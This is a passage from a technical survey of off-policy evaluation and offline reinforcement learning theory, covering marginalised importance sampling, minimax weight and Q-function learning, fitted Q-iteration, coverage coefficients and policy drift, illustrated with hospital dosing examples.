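because weighting the logged visits to (s, a) by W_t yields exactly the probability that π visits the pair at step t. Averaging the weight over all the histories that lead to the same pair cannot increase its second moment. For this reason, *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) describes marginal ratios as a further reduction of variance beyond step-wise weights.

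The reduction can still be small, because it depends on different histories reaching the same states. If action A instead leads to a new state at every step and B leads to a dead end, the behaviour policy reaches the twentieth decision only after 19 consecutive As. With visits averaged over the 20 steps, the visitation ratio is 2^t at the t-th decision, and its second moment is about 105,000. The Markov property lets the analyst pool rows from the same state, but the behaviour policy must have reached that state often enough.

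Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed applying importance sampling directly to visitation distributions. This approach, marginalised importance sampling, rests on the identity

J(π) = E_{d^π}[r]/(1 − γ) = E_μ[w^π · r]/(1 − γ).

If the analyst knew w^π, the reweighted average over n independent rows would have a standard error of at most V_max ‖w^π‖_{2,μ}/√n. This bound lacks the factor 1/(1 − γ) and the logarithm of the class size that appear in the central bound for fitted value functions. But w^π is unknown, so the analyst has to learn it or use a method that doesn't need it.

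### Weights as tests of a value function

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed two methods that combine a class F of value functions with a class W of weight functions. Minimax Q-function learning (MQL) builds on the telescoping lemma, which makes the error in the return equal to the average Bellman error weighted by w^π and divided by 1 − γ. Since w^π is unknown, MQL tries all the weights in W and chooses the f whose worst result is smallest:

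L_q(w, f) = |E_μ[w(s, a) · (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))]| / (1 − γ),

f̂ = argmin_{f∈F} max_{w∈W} L_q(w, f).

If W contains w^π, then |J_f(π) − J(π)| = L_q(w^π, f) ≤ max_w L_q(w, f), so a small loss guarantees a small error in the return. If F contains Q^π, some f in F achieves a small loss, because the Bellman error of Q^π is zero at every state-action pair and therefore averages to zero under every weighting. Adding weights to W therefore cannot rule out Q^π, although it increases the sampling error.

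MQL does not need Bellman completeness because, unlike Bellman residual minimisation, it never squares the Bellman error. It therefore has no noise term to subtract and does not need to represent T^π f.

In the three-state clinic, the function class contained only the true values (0.5, 2, 0) and the rival (0.4, 1.6, 0), and the corrected squared loss was 0 for both. The rival's Bellman errors are 0 at "ill", −0.2 at "recovered" and 0 at "chronic", and π spends a quarter of its discounted visits in "recovered". Weighting these errors by w^π gives the rival a loss of ¼·0.2/½ = 0.1, which is exactly the error in its estimate of the return. The true values have a loss of 0, so MQL picks them from the same class.

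MQL controls only an average of the Bellman errors, so the chosen f can be wrong about individual states. In the two-state clinic, the constant function (1, 1) has Bellman errors of ½ and −½, which cancel under d^π. It gives the correct return of 1 but understates the value of "recovered" by half. Uehara and colleagues point out that such a constant always passes the test when w^π is the only weight in W.

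### Value functions as tests of the weights

Minimax weight learning (MWL) reverses the roles. It learns a weight function w and reports J_w(π) = E_μ[w·r]/(1 − γ). The true ratio satisfies a balance condition for every bounded function f:

E_{s∼d₀}[f(s, π)] = E_μ[w^π · (f(s, a) − γf(s′, π))] / (1 − γ).

Both sides count how much of f the policy π collects, the left from its starting states and the right from its weighted visits. MWL looks for the weights whose worst violation of this condition is smallest:

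L_w(w, f) = |E_{s∼d₀}[f(s, π)] + E_μ[w · (γf(s′, π) − f(s, a))]/(1 − γ)|,

ŵ = argmin_{w∈W} max_{f∈F} L_w(w, f).

When f = Q^π, the expected value of Q^π(s, a) − γQ^π(s′, π) equals the reward by the Bellman equation, so the violation equals |J(π) − J_w(π)|. The error in the estimated return is therefore at most max_f L_w(w, f) whenever F contains Q^π. If W contains w^π, the smallest possible loss is 0. Like MQL, MWL needs two realizability conditions instead of completeness, and only one next state per row. Unlike Liu and colleagues' method, it doesn't require the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

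One can combine a value function f and a weight function w in a doubly robust estimate:

E_{s∼d₀}[f(s, π)] + E_μ[w · (r + γf(s′, π) − f(s, a))]/(1 − γ).

With unlimited data, the estimate equals J(π) if either f = Q^π or w = w^π. Its error is an average of products of the error in w and the error in f, so the estimate can be very accurate even when w and f are each only moderately accurate.

### The second moment and the largest weight

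With a finite log, MQL estimates each L_q(w, f) by an average over n rows. Each row contributes w · (f − r − γf′), whose size is at most V_max times the weight and whose variance is at most V_max² E_μ[w²]. Bernstein's inequality bounds the sampling error of an average by one term that depends on the variance and another that depends on the range. For non-negative weights, this gives

|J_f̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · [√(M·L/n) + B·L/n],

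where L = log(|F||W|/δ), M is the largest second moment of any weight function in W, and B is the largest value that any of them takes. Jiang and Xie first state a cruder bound of order B√(L/n), then note that Bernstein's inequality improves it when the weights average 1 over the data. M is then at most B, so the leading term is never worse than √(B·L/n).

In the two-action bandit with the rare drug, M is 1.98 and B is 100 if W contains only the true ratio. The two terms are equal at n = B²L/M, roughly 5,000·L. For a million candidate value functions and a 5% chance of failure, L is about 17, so n is about 85,000 rows. The second moment determines the error in larger logs, and the largest weight determines it in smaller ones because a single appearance of the rare drug can shift the average weight. In a log of 10,000 rows, the drug appears once on average, and one appearance more or less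 changes the average weight by 100/10,000, or 0.01.

The analyst can remove the second term by changing the estimator. Median-of-means splits the rows into k groups, averages within each group and takes the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each average is within 2σ√(k/n) of the truth with probability at least ¾, where σ² is the variance of one row's contribution. The median's error can exceed this distance only if the errors of at least half the averages do, and the probability of that falls exponentially in k. With k of order L, the error is of order √(M·L/n), and the bound no longer includes the largest weight.

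In problems small enough to give each state-action pair its own parameter, Uehara and colleagues derive the exact limiting variance. For the return multiplied by 1 − γ, it is

E_μ[(w^π)² · (r + γQ^π(s′, π) − Q^π(s, a))²] / n,

and it matches the lower bound for this problem. The squared ratio multiplies the noise in a single step, so uneven coverage does little harm where the next state is predictable. In the one-state example nothing is random except the logged action, and this variance is zero. A finite second moment also marks a boundary for what is achievable. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* reports a result of Mehrabi and Wager for a single long trajectory of length T. If the ratio's second moment is finite, an estimator with truncated weights reaches the usual 1/T rate for the squared error. If it is infinite, consistent estimation is still possible but slower, and over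 the class of problems they consider no method avoids the slowdown.

### What if the weight class lacks the ratio?

Replacing completeness with the condition that W contain w^π may seem like a poor trade. An analyst can choose F using medical knowledge about which patients do well. But the ratio w^π also depends on how a whole hospital's habits interact with the course of the disease, and few people have intuitions about its shape. When π leaves the support of the data, the ratio doesn't exist as a finite function, whereas Q^π always does.

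The condition is stricter than MQL needs. The expression inside the absolute value of L_q is linear in w, so W need not contain w^π itself if it contains functions whose weighted average is w^π. More generally, Jiang and Xie require only some function w that satisfies E_μ[w · b] = E_{d^π}[b] for the Bellman errors b that members of F can produce. Such a function may be much smaller than w^π and easy to build from known features. The condition for MWL can be relaxed in a similar way. If Q^π is its only test function, a constant weight equal to the ratio of the two policies' average rewards is enough. These weaker conditions help when F is simple. If F is rich enough to produce almost any Bellman error, the only weight that works for all of them is w^π.

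### Training and tuning the weights

Like Bellman residual minimisation, MQL and MWL minimise over one function class while maximising over another. When the test functions form a ball in a kernel space, the inner maximum has a closed form and only a minimisation remains. When both classes are linear in the same features, the two methods give the same estimate as a classical least-squares method. When both classes are neural networks, training can again be difficult, and Jiang and Xie give this as one reason the methods are not more widely used.

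Published tests of these methods have given mixed results. On CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, Uehara and colleagues found that MQL had the lowest error of the four methods they compared. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) left out the DICE methods, which learn visitation ratios through related minimax problems, because their performance was unsatisfactory. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested two of them, DualDICE and GenDICE, on simulated sepsis treatment. Most of their error came from bias, whereas most of the error in ordinary importance sampling came from variance. Their training was also highly sensitive to the random seed. The comparison put them at some disadvantage, because they estimate discounted visits over an infinite horizon and the sepsis simulations end after a fixed number of steps.

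*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) introduces a method, FORE, that avoids the maximisation. FORE starts with all weights equal to 1. It then repeatedly moves the weighted log one step forward under π, mixes in the starting states with weight 1 − γ, and fits a new weight function to the result. The exact update shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from w^π, another measure of distance between distributions, to at most γ times its previous value. The fit minimises the same divergence, so it does not undo this progress as long as the class of weight functions contains w^π. FORE needs neither a second function class nor completeness. However, its guarantee assumes bounded log-ratios and has a constant that grows with a power of the largest weight the class allows, whereas MQL's guarantee depends only mildly on the second moment.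 A variant for incomplete coverage counts only the visits before π first reaches an uncovered pair, which gives a lower bound on the return when rewards are non-negative.

Tuning is still difficult even without a maximisation, because the log contains no correct weights to compare with the fitted ones. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) therefore corrects the weights after training. The method keeps the ranking of the fitted weights but adjusts their sizes until the balance condition holds on average among rows with the same weight. In 960 paired comparisons on simulated robot locomotion, covering MWL, DualDICE, NeuralDICE and FORE, the mean error in the policy's value fell from 2.99 to 0.71. The benefit depended on the effective sample size, which, as a share of the log, is 1 divided by the second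 moment of the normalised weights.

| Effective sample size before correction | Second moment of the fitted weights | Change in mean value error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of the log | At most 2 | −80.8% |
| 10% to 50% | 2 to 10 | −74.7% |
| Below 10% | Above 10 | +16.8% |

The correction thus made the results worse where the fitted weights indicated the poorest coverage. It also raised FORE's mean error from 0.465 to 1.03, although it reduced the errors of the other three methods. Much of the instability in learned weights seems repairable, but only when the log covers the policy reasonably well.

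### When the records do not contain the full state

If the recorded features omit something that affects the patient's future, they do not form a Markov state. An analyst can restore the Markov property by treating the whole history of observations and actions as the state. But only one path leads to each history, so the ratio of visits no longer averages over paths and is again the product of the action ratios along that history. Uehara and colleagues show that step-wise importance sampling is a case of MWL, with histories as states and a sufficiently rich class of test functions.

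Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, propose coverage conditions on the hidden states, which may be few even when there are many histories. Belief coverage requires the logged histories to produce sufficiently varied beliefs about the hidden state. Outcome coverage requires that later observations and actions distinguish the hidden states. Under both conditions, the error bounds grow polynomially with the horizon. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) examines how far such results extend to policies that depend on the history.

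They do not extend to every such behaviour policy. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step, one action keeps the current lane and two others switch to a fixed lane. The policy under evaluation always keeps its lane. Its return is ¼ or ¾ depending on which lane it enters at the first step, and that lane is the only unknown. Any switch in a logged episode erases the information about which lane was entered first. The behaviour policy keeps its lane with probability ⅓ at first and ⅔ at each later step until it switches. Doctors who usually continue a treatment once they have started it behave similarly.

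Both lanes appear often in the log, and the coverage constants, including versions of belief and outcome coverage, stay bounded at every horizon. But only episodes with no switch are informative, and they make up ⅓·(⅔)^(H−2) of the log. To identify the right return with 90% probability, the best estimator needs 43 episodes at H = 4 and 143,982 at H = 24. Both counts are about 6.4 times the second moment of the trajectory weight up to the final observation, which is 6.75 at H = 4 and about 22,400 at H = 24. If the log included the lane after the first step, four episodes would be enough at any horizon.

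Evaluation can still be feasible when different histories lead to nearly the same beliefs and the environment responds smoothly to small differences in belief. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* groups histories with similar beliefs and avoids exponential growth with the horizon under specific smoothness conditions. Results of this kind do not apply to Jajoo's construction. They require additional coverage and a process in which the influence of the distant past fades, but in the corridor the behaviour policy's next action can depend on a switch made arbitrarily long ago.

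## Fitted Q-iteration and coverage of the learned policy

A hospital that wants a better dosing rule, and not only an estimate for one draft, has to compare many policies using the same log. Most algorithms for this task estimate the value of acting optimally and then choose the action with the highest estimate in each state. The optimal action-value function Q* gives the return from taking action a in state s and making the best possible choices afterwards. It is the only bounded function that satisfies f = Tf, where

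(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_{a′} f(s′, a′)]

is the Bellman optimality operator. It differs from T^π in using the highest value at the next state instead of the average over the actions of π. Write π_f for the greedy policy of f, which picks the action with the highest f(s, a) in every state. The greedy policy of Q* is an optimal policy, π*.

### A sequence of regressions

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) approximates Q* by repeated lookahead. It starts from any function f₀ in the class F. In round k it computes a target for each row of the log from the previous function and fits a new function to these targets by least squares:

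f_k = argmin_{f∈F} (1/n) Σ (f(s, a) − r − γ max_{a′} f_{k−1}(s′, a′))².

The best possible prediction of the target is Tf_{k−1}, so each round is an approximate lookahead. The previous function stays fixed during the fit, so the noise from the next state is the same for every candidate and the double-sampling problem does not arise. Ordinary regression software can do the fit. Jiang and Xie describe FQI as the theoretical prototype of Q-learning with neural networks.

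In the two-state clinic with γ = ½, exact regressions starting from (0, 0) give (0, 1), then (0.5, 1.5), then (0.75, 1.75). The distance to the true values (1, 2) halves each round.

The analysis assumes Bellman completeness, now for T. With realizability alone, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996, the iteration can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter linear class. A variant of the clinic shows how. Set γ = 0.9 and both rewards to 0, so that the true values are (0, 0), and use the class θ·(1, 2). Both states lead to "recovered", so both targets are 0.9 · 2θ = 1.8θ. If half the rows come from each state, least squares gives the new parameter

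θ′ = (1 · 1.8θ + 2 · 1.8θ) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08θ.

Any initial error grows about 2,200-fold over 100 rounds. The second moment of the density ratio is only 1.64, so poor coverage is not the cause.

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, measure how far a class F is from completeness by its inherent Bellman error, the largest distance, over all g in F, between Tg and the nearest member of F. This error is infinite in examples like this one, so their bound correctly allows for divergence. They also compare drawing fresh data in every round with reusing the same data throughout, as FQI must do with a fixed log. Reuse makes the errors of different rounds dependent, but they find that it causes no serious loss of performance.

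### How an error in one round reaches the final policy

The path of an error is easiest to follow when the policy is fixed, so that each round averages over the actions of π instead of maximising. Jiang and Xie treat K rounds as the solution of a K-step problem, in which f₁ estimates the return with one step left, f₂ the return with two steps left, and so on. With f₀ = 0, a version of the telescoping lemma gives

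J_{f_K}(π) − J_K(π) = Σ_{t=0}^{K−1} γ^t E_{d_t}[f_{K−t} − T^π f_{K−t−1}],

where J_K(π) is the return from the first K steps and d_t is the distribution of the state-action pair at step t. The error of the last round enters at the first decision, without a discount. The error of the first round enters at step K − 1 and has shrunk by a factor of γ^{K−1}. Since each step meets the error of a different round, the log has to cover d_t separately for every t. Covering the overall visitation distribution d^π is not enough for this argument.

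Learning a policy adds a further loss. The functions f_K, f_{K−1}, … together describe a policy that changes over time, acting greedily for f_K at the first decision, for f_{K−1} at the second, and so on. FQI instead uses the greedy policy of f_K at every step. Suppose no round makes an error larger than e at any state-action pair. The operator T shrinks the error from the previous round by a factor of γ, and the new round adds at most e, so the bound on the error of f_K approaches e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ) as K grows. The greedy policy may choose an action that f_K overvalues by this amount over one that it undervalues by as much. It can repeat this mistake at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ)².

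*Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) proves in a few lines that the corresponding bound for functions of the state alone is 2γe/(1 − γ)², which is 180e at γ = 0.9 and 19,800e at γ = 0.99. Xie and Jiang cite a result by Scherrer and Lesner that the squared dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is tight for iterative methods of this kind. Scherrer and Lesner also avoided the square by cycling through a sequence of about 1/(1 − γ) policies instead of repeating one. At γ = 0.99 this means storing about 100 policies, which Xie and Jiang believe is why the idea is not widely used in practice.

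### From suprema at each step to a second moment

The bound above uses the largest error over all states, but least squares only makes the average squared error over the log small. Munos resolved this mismatch by tracking the errors state by state. In his analysis, the error of round k contributes to the final policy's loss through a product of transition matrices, one for each later round. Each matrix moves the state distribution one step forward under either π* or the greedy policy of one of the rounds. The product therefore gives the distribution of a patient's state after several doctors in turn have each applied a different rule for one step. If this distribution is at most C times the data distribution at every state, the average squared error under it is at most C times the average over the log.

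Munos's concentration coefficient bounds this ratio from above for the discounted future-state distributions of all policies, including those that change over time. He also considered a simpler coefficient, which compares only the one-step transition probabilities with the data. The simpler coefficient is small when transitions are very noisy, but it equals N in his example of a chain of N states with deterministic moves. The coefficient for future states can stay small in the same chain, however large N is.

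Munos and Szepesvári define the coefficient step by step. Write d₀P^{π₁}…P^{π_m} for the state distribution after m steps, when the process starts from d₀ and follows π₁ for one step, then π₂, and so on. With μ as the data distribution over states,

c(m) = sup_{π₁,…,π_m} ‖d₀P^{π₁}…P^{π_m} / μ‖_∞,

C = (1 − γ)² Σ_{m≥1} m γ^{m−1} c(m).

The weights add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the c(m). The mean of m under these weights is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9. This definition is pessimistic in two ways. Each c(m) uses the worst sequence of m policies, chosen separately for each m, although a single run of the algorithm produces only one sequence. Each c(m) also depends only on the state with the largest ratio, even if the policies rarely reach that state.

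Farahmand and colleagues improved on both points in 2010. Their theorem covers value iteration with functions V_k of the state, and ε_k = TV_k − V_{k+1} is the error of one round. For the expected loss in return after K rounds, it implies

J(π*) − J(π_K) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · [√C_K · √(Σ_k α_k ‖ε_k‖²_{2,μ}) + 2γ^K V_max],

α_k = (1 − γ)γ^{K−k−1} / (1 − γ^{K+1}), for k = 0, …, K − 1.

(The full theorem has a free exponent that shifts the weights α_k between the two square roots. The form above sets it to ½.) The coefficient is

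C_K = ((1 − γ)/2)² sup_π Σ_k α_k [Σ_{m≥0} γ^m (c(m, K−k; π) + c(m+1, K−k−1; π))]².

Here c(m₁, m₂; π) is the L2 norm, under the data distribution, of a density ratio whose numerator is the state distribution after starting from d₀ and following π for m₁ steps, then π* for m₂ steps. The supremum is now outside the sums, so the same policy π appears in every term. If every L2 norm is at most c̄, the inner sum is at most 2c̄/(1 − γ) and √C_K is at most c̄.

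The weights α_k, which show how much each round matters, shrink by a factor of γ for each round further back, for the same reason as in the K-step identity. At γ = 0.9, the last 22 rounds carry about 90% of the weight in a long run. Earlier bounds used the largest error of any round, which hid this pattern. Farahmand and colleagues tested its practical use on a chain with 100 states and two actions, drawing new samples every 20 rounds. Increasing the sample size over time gave a clearly smaller error than keeping it constant, with almost the same total number of samples. An analyst with a fixed log cannot collect more data for the later rounds, but can use a more flexible function class in them, as Farahmand and colleagues also suggest.

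The gain from replacing the supremum is harder to judge from the paper's own example. In a chain of N states with evenly spread data, a policy drifts towards one end and eventually stays near a single state. The largest ratio approaches N and the L2 norm approaches √N, so for N = 1,000 they are near 1,000 and 32. But when the older bound measures errors by their mean square, it contains the square root of the largest ratio, which is also √N. Farahmand and colleagues report an improvement from N^{1/2} to N^{1/4}, but their theorem does not support this because √C_K scales with the L2 norm, not with its square root. The gain comes when a policy has large ratios on only a small share of its visits, as with the rarely used drug.

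### One Bellman error instead of many rounds

Even with L2 norms, coefficients computed separately for each step can be large when the data match the policy's visitation distribution exactly. Xie and Jiang show this with a chain of states s₀, s₁, …, s_L and a single action, which moves the process one state along until it reaches s_L and stays there. The data distribution is the visitation distribution of the only policy, so w^π = 1 everywhere and its second moment is 1. At step t < L, however, the process is certain to be in s_t, which makes up only a share (1 − γ)γ^t of the data. The ratio for that step is therefore 1/((1 − γ)γ^t), which is at least 1/(1 − γ). From step L onwards the ratio is 1/γ^L, which is also at least 1/(1 − γ) if the chain is long enough. At γ = 0.9, L = 22 is long enough, and every average of the per-step coefficients is then at least 10. Using the second moment at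 each step instead of the largest ratio gives the same values, because the process is in a single state at each step.

To use the whole visitation distribution, Xie and Jiang drop the rounds and bound the loss by the Bellman error of one function. For any function f and any comparison policy π,

J(π) − J(π_f) ≤ E_{d^π}[Tf − f]/(1 − γ) + E_{d^{π_f}}[f − Tf]/(1 − γ).

The proof inserts the value that f predicts for each policy:

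J(π) − J(π_f) = [J(π) − J_f(π)] + [J_f(π) − J_f(π_f)] + [J_f(π_f) − J(π_f)].

The middle bracket is at most 0 because π_f chooses actions that maximize f. By the telescoping lemma, the first bracket equals E_{d^π}[T^π f − f]/(1 − γ). Replacing T^π f with Tf cannot decrease this expression, because a maximum is at least as large as an average. The same lemma shows that the last bracket equals the second term of the bound, since T^{π_f} f = Tf.

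The first term of the bound is large if f undervalues what the comparison policy would encounter. The second is large if f overvalues what the learned policy would encounter. Both are averages of signed errors, and the horizon factor 1/(1 − γ) appears once in each instead of being squared. Changing to the data distribution and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

J(π) − J(π_f) ≤ (‖w^π‖_{2,μ} + ‖w^{π_f}‖_{2,μ}) · ‖f − Tf‖_{2,μ} / (1 − γ).

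This is the central bound for evaluation again, with one L2 norm for each of the two policies.

Xie and Jiang analyse two algorithms that make the right-hand side small. Minimax squared Bellman optimality error minimisation (MSBO) carries over the corrected loss from policy evaluation, with a maximum over actions in the targets. It chooses

f̂ = argmin_{f∈F} max_{g∈G} [L(f; f) − L(g; f)],

where L(g; f) is the average squared error when g predicts r + γ max_{a′} f(s′, a′). If F contains Q* and G contains Tf for every f in F, then with probability at least 1 − δ

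max_{π∈Π} J(π) − J(π_f̂) ≲ √C_eff · V_max/(1 − γ) · √(log(|F||G|/δ)/n),

where Π contains the greedy policies of all functions in F, and C_eff is the largest second moment E_μ[(w^π)²] among them. The comparison policy need not belong to Π, provided that the maximum in C_eff includes it.

The required sample size grows with 1/(1 − γ)², as in evaluation, but with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ in Chen and Jiang's guarantee for FQI. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100 million.

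The better bound does not hold for FQI, because FQI does not directly minimise the Bellman error of its final function. Each f_k is approximately consistent with f_{k−1}, not with itself. Suppose the two-state clinic's log contains only rows from "ill". Each round then sets the value of "ill" to γ times the previous value of "recovered", and can set the new value of "recovered" to anything. The two values may contradict each other in every round, even on the logged rows. MSBO could also assign any value to "recovered", but it would assign a matching value to "ill". Neither method has a guarantee here, since the log never covers "recovered". If FQI converges, its solution coincides with that of MSBO for G = F, as Chen and Jiang showed.

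The second algorithm, minimax average Bellman optimality error minimisation (MABO), is the learning version of MQL. It tests each candidate with a class W of weight functions:

f̂ = argmin_{f∈F} max_{w∈W} |(1/n) Σ w(s, a) · (r + γ max_{a′} f(s′, a′) − f(s, a))|.

As in MQL, this removes G and the completeness condition. Instead, the density ratio of every policy in Π must be a weighted sum of functions in W, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 1. W can be small when the transition matrix has low rank. Xie and Jiang show that if the rank is k, some class of at most (k + 1)|F| weight functions suffices, although an analyst would still have to find it.

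| Method | Condition on the function classes | Horizon factor | Coverage in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQI | F contains Tf for every f in F | 1/(1 − γ)² | State distributions at each separate step |
| MSBO | F contains Q*; G contains Tf for every f in F | 1/(1 − γ) | Largest second moment of w^π over Π |
| MABO | F contains Q*; sums of functions in W give w^π for every π in Π | 1/(1 − γ) | Largest second moment in W, and the largest weight in a smaller term |

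When F does not quite contain Q*, √C_eff multiplies the resulting error in the MSBO bound. In the MABO bound, coverage affects only the sampling error, which more data reduces. Consider one candidate with a small Bellman error everywhere and another whose error is equally small on the logged data but much larger on the states and actions its own greedy policy would visit. MSBO gives both the same score, while MABO, given the right weights, selects the first. However, MABO's sampling error has an extra term for the largest weight, as MQL's does but MSBO's does not. Superfluous functions in W also weaken MABO's advantage, because the algorithm must then keep errors small under weightings that correspond to no policy.

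### Why the guarantees require coverage of every candidate

All of these guarantees involve the density ratio of the learned policy. This policy is not known in advance because it depends on which rows are in the log. The proofs therefore require all-policy coverage, meaning that the log must cover every policy the algorithm might output.

Choosing the actions with the highest estimated values tends to lead the learned policy to poorly covered actions, because their estimates are noisier and more likely to be far too high. Suppose a bandit has 51 actions, or arms, with rewards of 0 or 1. One arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and 1,000 rows in the log. The other fifty each have a mean of 0.3 and one row. An algorithm that estimates each arm by its average reward and picks the highest will choose a bad arm if any of the fifty single rewards is a 1, since the good arm's average is close to 0.6. The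 probability that all fifty are 0 is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 1 in 56 million. On average, fifteen bad arms have an estimate of 1, and the algorithm picks one of them even though its mean reward is only 0.3.

Each of the fifty estimates is unbiased, so an analyst who picked one bad arm in advance would estimate its value correctly on average. The bias comes from choosing the arm with the highest estimate. In the performance-difference bound, the first term is close to 0 because the estimate for the good arm is accurate. The second term is the overestimate for the chosen arm, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The bound is therefore about 0.7, while the actual loss is 0.3, because the proof drops the middle bracket, which is −0.4 here.

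The estimates also look good on the log as a whole. If fifteen arms are overestimated by 0.7 and thirty-five underestimated by 0.3, the mean squared error over the 1,050 rows is

(15 · 0.49 + 35 · 0.09)/1,050 = 0.01,

so the root-mean-square error is only 0.1. For the policy that always picks the good arm, the second moment of the ratio is 1,050/1,000 = 1.05. For a policy that always picks one of the bad arms, it is 1,050. The Cauchy–Schwarz version of the bound is then (1.02 + 32.4) · 0.1 ≈ 3.3, which says nothing about rewards between 0 and 1.

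More data on the bad arms solves the problem. With 40 rows for each of them, the log has 3,000 rows, the largest second moment falls to 75, and the chance of picking a bad arm is below 1%. But collecting those rows means giving inferior treatments 2,000 times to learn that they are inferior. In a bandit, the analyst can see from the row counts which arms the log covers poorly, but in a problem with several steps the density ratio is unknown. Pessimistic algorithms, which choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value, remove the need to cover the bad arms.

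### When no log can cover every policy

In some processes, the hospital cannot achieve all-policy coverage however it collects its data. Jiang and Xie give an example from Chen and Jiang. The states form a tree in which each action leads to a new state and no two paths meet, and an episode consists of H decisions among |A| actions. There are |A|^H possible final state-action pairs, and each has a policy that reaches it with certainty. The data probabilities at the last step sum to 1, so at least one final pair has a probability of at most |A|^(−H). For the policy that leads there, the ratio at the last step is at least |A|^H, and the second moment at that step is just as large because the policy visits no other pair. With the 25 dose combinations of the sepsis system and five decisions, |A|^H is about 9.8 million.

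A process has this shape when its state is the patient's entire history. The large coefficient reflects a real difficulty, because if only one final state-action pair earns a reward and the log does not contain it, the data provide no evidence of which pair it is.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, separate what the process makes possible from what a particular log achieves. They define coverability as the best sup-norm concentrability that any data distribution could achieve:

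C_cov = inf_{μ₁,…,μ_H} sup_{π∈Π, h} ‖d_h^π / μ_h‖_∞,

where d_h^π is the distribution of state-action pairs at step h under π, and μ_h is the data distribution for that step. The infimum ranges over all data distributions, including ones that only somebody with full knowledge of the process could design.

Coverability is the largest value of Σ p_h(s, a) over the H steps, where p_h(s, a) is the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches the pair (s, a) at step h. To see this, note that a coefficient of C requires μ_h(s, a) ≥ p_h(s, a)/C for every pair. Summing over the pairs gives 1 ≥ Σ p_h(s, a)/C, so C is at least Σ p_h(s, a). Data distributed in proportion to p_h achieve this value. Coverability is at most the number of state-action pairs, since each p_h(s, a) is at most 1. It is also at most the number of policies in Π, because if the data mix the visits of all M policies equally,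 no policy visits a pair more than M times as often as the data do.

In the tree, each of the |A|^H final pairs contributes 1, so coverability is |A|^H. Coverability can be small even with many states if different paths lead to similar situations. For example, a video game's observations are images, but its dynamics may depend on a few hidden states that each image reveals. Coverability then scales with the number of hidden states, not the number of possible images. Jiang and Xie give a similar result for transition probabilities of rank d, where some data distribution achieves a coefficient of at most d|A| for any policy class.

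Xie and colleagues prove that when coverability is small and Bellman completeness holds, an existing exploration method, GOLF, learns efficiently without being told which data distribution has good coverage. Over T episodes, each with total reward between 0 and 1, it loses reward of order H√(C_cov·T) relative to the optimal policy, up to logarithmic factors. An offline algorithm, which cannot experiment, has only the coverage of its log. The bandit with 51 arms has a coverability of 51, which a log with equal numbers of rows per arm would achieve, but the log with 1,000 rows on one arm has a coefficient of 1,050.

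## Policies that drift from the data or leave its support

A policy can end up far from the data without ever making a very unusual decision. Suppose that each morning a doctor either continues a drug or stops it for good, and the state is the number of days the patient has been on the drug. The doctors in the log continue with probability β = 0.5, and a draft guideline would continue with probability α. At α = 0.7, the guideline continues only 1.4 times as often as the doctors on any one day, but this factor compounds daily.

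After t days, the doctors' patients are still in the corridor with probability β^t and the guideline's patients with probability α^t. The density ratio for that state is (α/β)^t, and the state contributes

β^t · (α/β)^{2t} = (α²/β)^t

to the second moment. All other patients are in the exit state, which contributes (1 − α^t)²/(1 − β^t). This is at most 1 when α is at least β.

| α | Share of the guideline's patients in the corridor at step 20 | Largest ratio at step 20 | Second moment at step 20 |
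|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 38 | 1.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 837 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 12,089 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 127,482 | 15,500 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The largest ratio grows with t for every α above 0.5, but the corridor's share of the second moment grows only if α² exceeds β, which here means α above 0.707. At α = 0.7, that share shrinks by 2% a day, and the whole second moment peaks at about 1.76 around the tenth day before falling back towards 1. At α = 0.9, the share grows by 62% a day. The data required by the central bound is proportional to the second moment, so raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies the requirement for day 20 by about 9,300.

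Discounting slightly reduces the effect of the drift. If μ is the doctors' own visitation distribution and the corridor has no end, the second moment over all steps is finite when γα² is below β. With γ = 0.9, α can be as high as 0.745.

If the doctors never continue the drug, then β = 0 and the log contains no data from the corridor beyond its first position. For any α above 0, the ratio at those later positions is infinite, and so are both norms. The central bound then gives no information, even for a guideline that continues the drug in one case out of a thousand.

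### Cutting the bound at a threshold

A weaker bound survives if we treat the poorly covered pairs separately. Choose a threshold M and write b for the Bellman error f − T^π f. Then

E_{d^π}[b] = E_μ[w^π · 1{w^π ≤ M} · b] + E_{d^π}[b · 1{w^π > M}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cauchy–Schwarz handles the first term. In the second, |b| is at most V_max, because f and T^π f both lie between 0 and V_max. By the telescoping lemma,

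|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ [‖w^π · 1{w^π ≤ M}‖_{2,μ} · ‖b‖_{2,μ} + V_max · d^π(w^π > M)] / (1 − γ).

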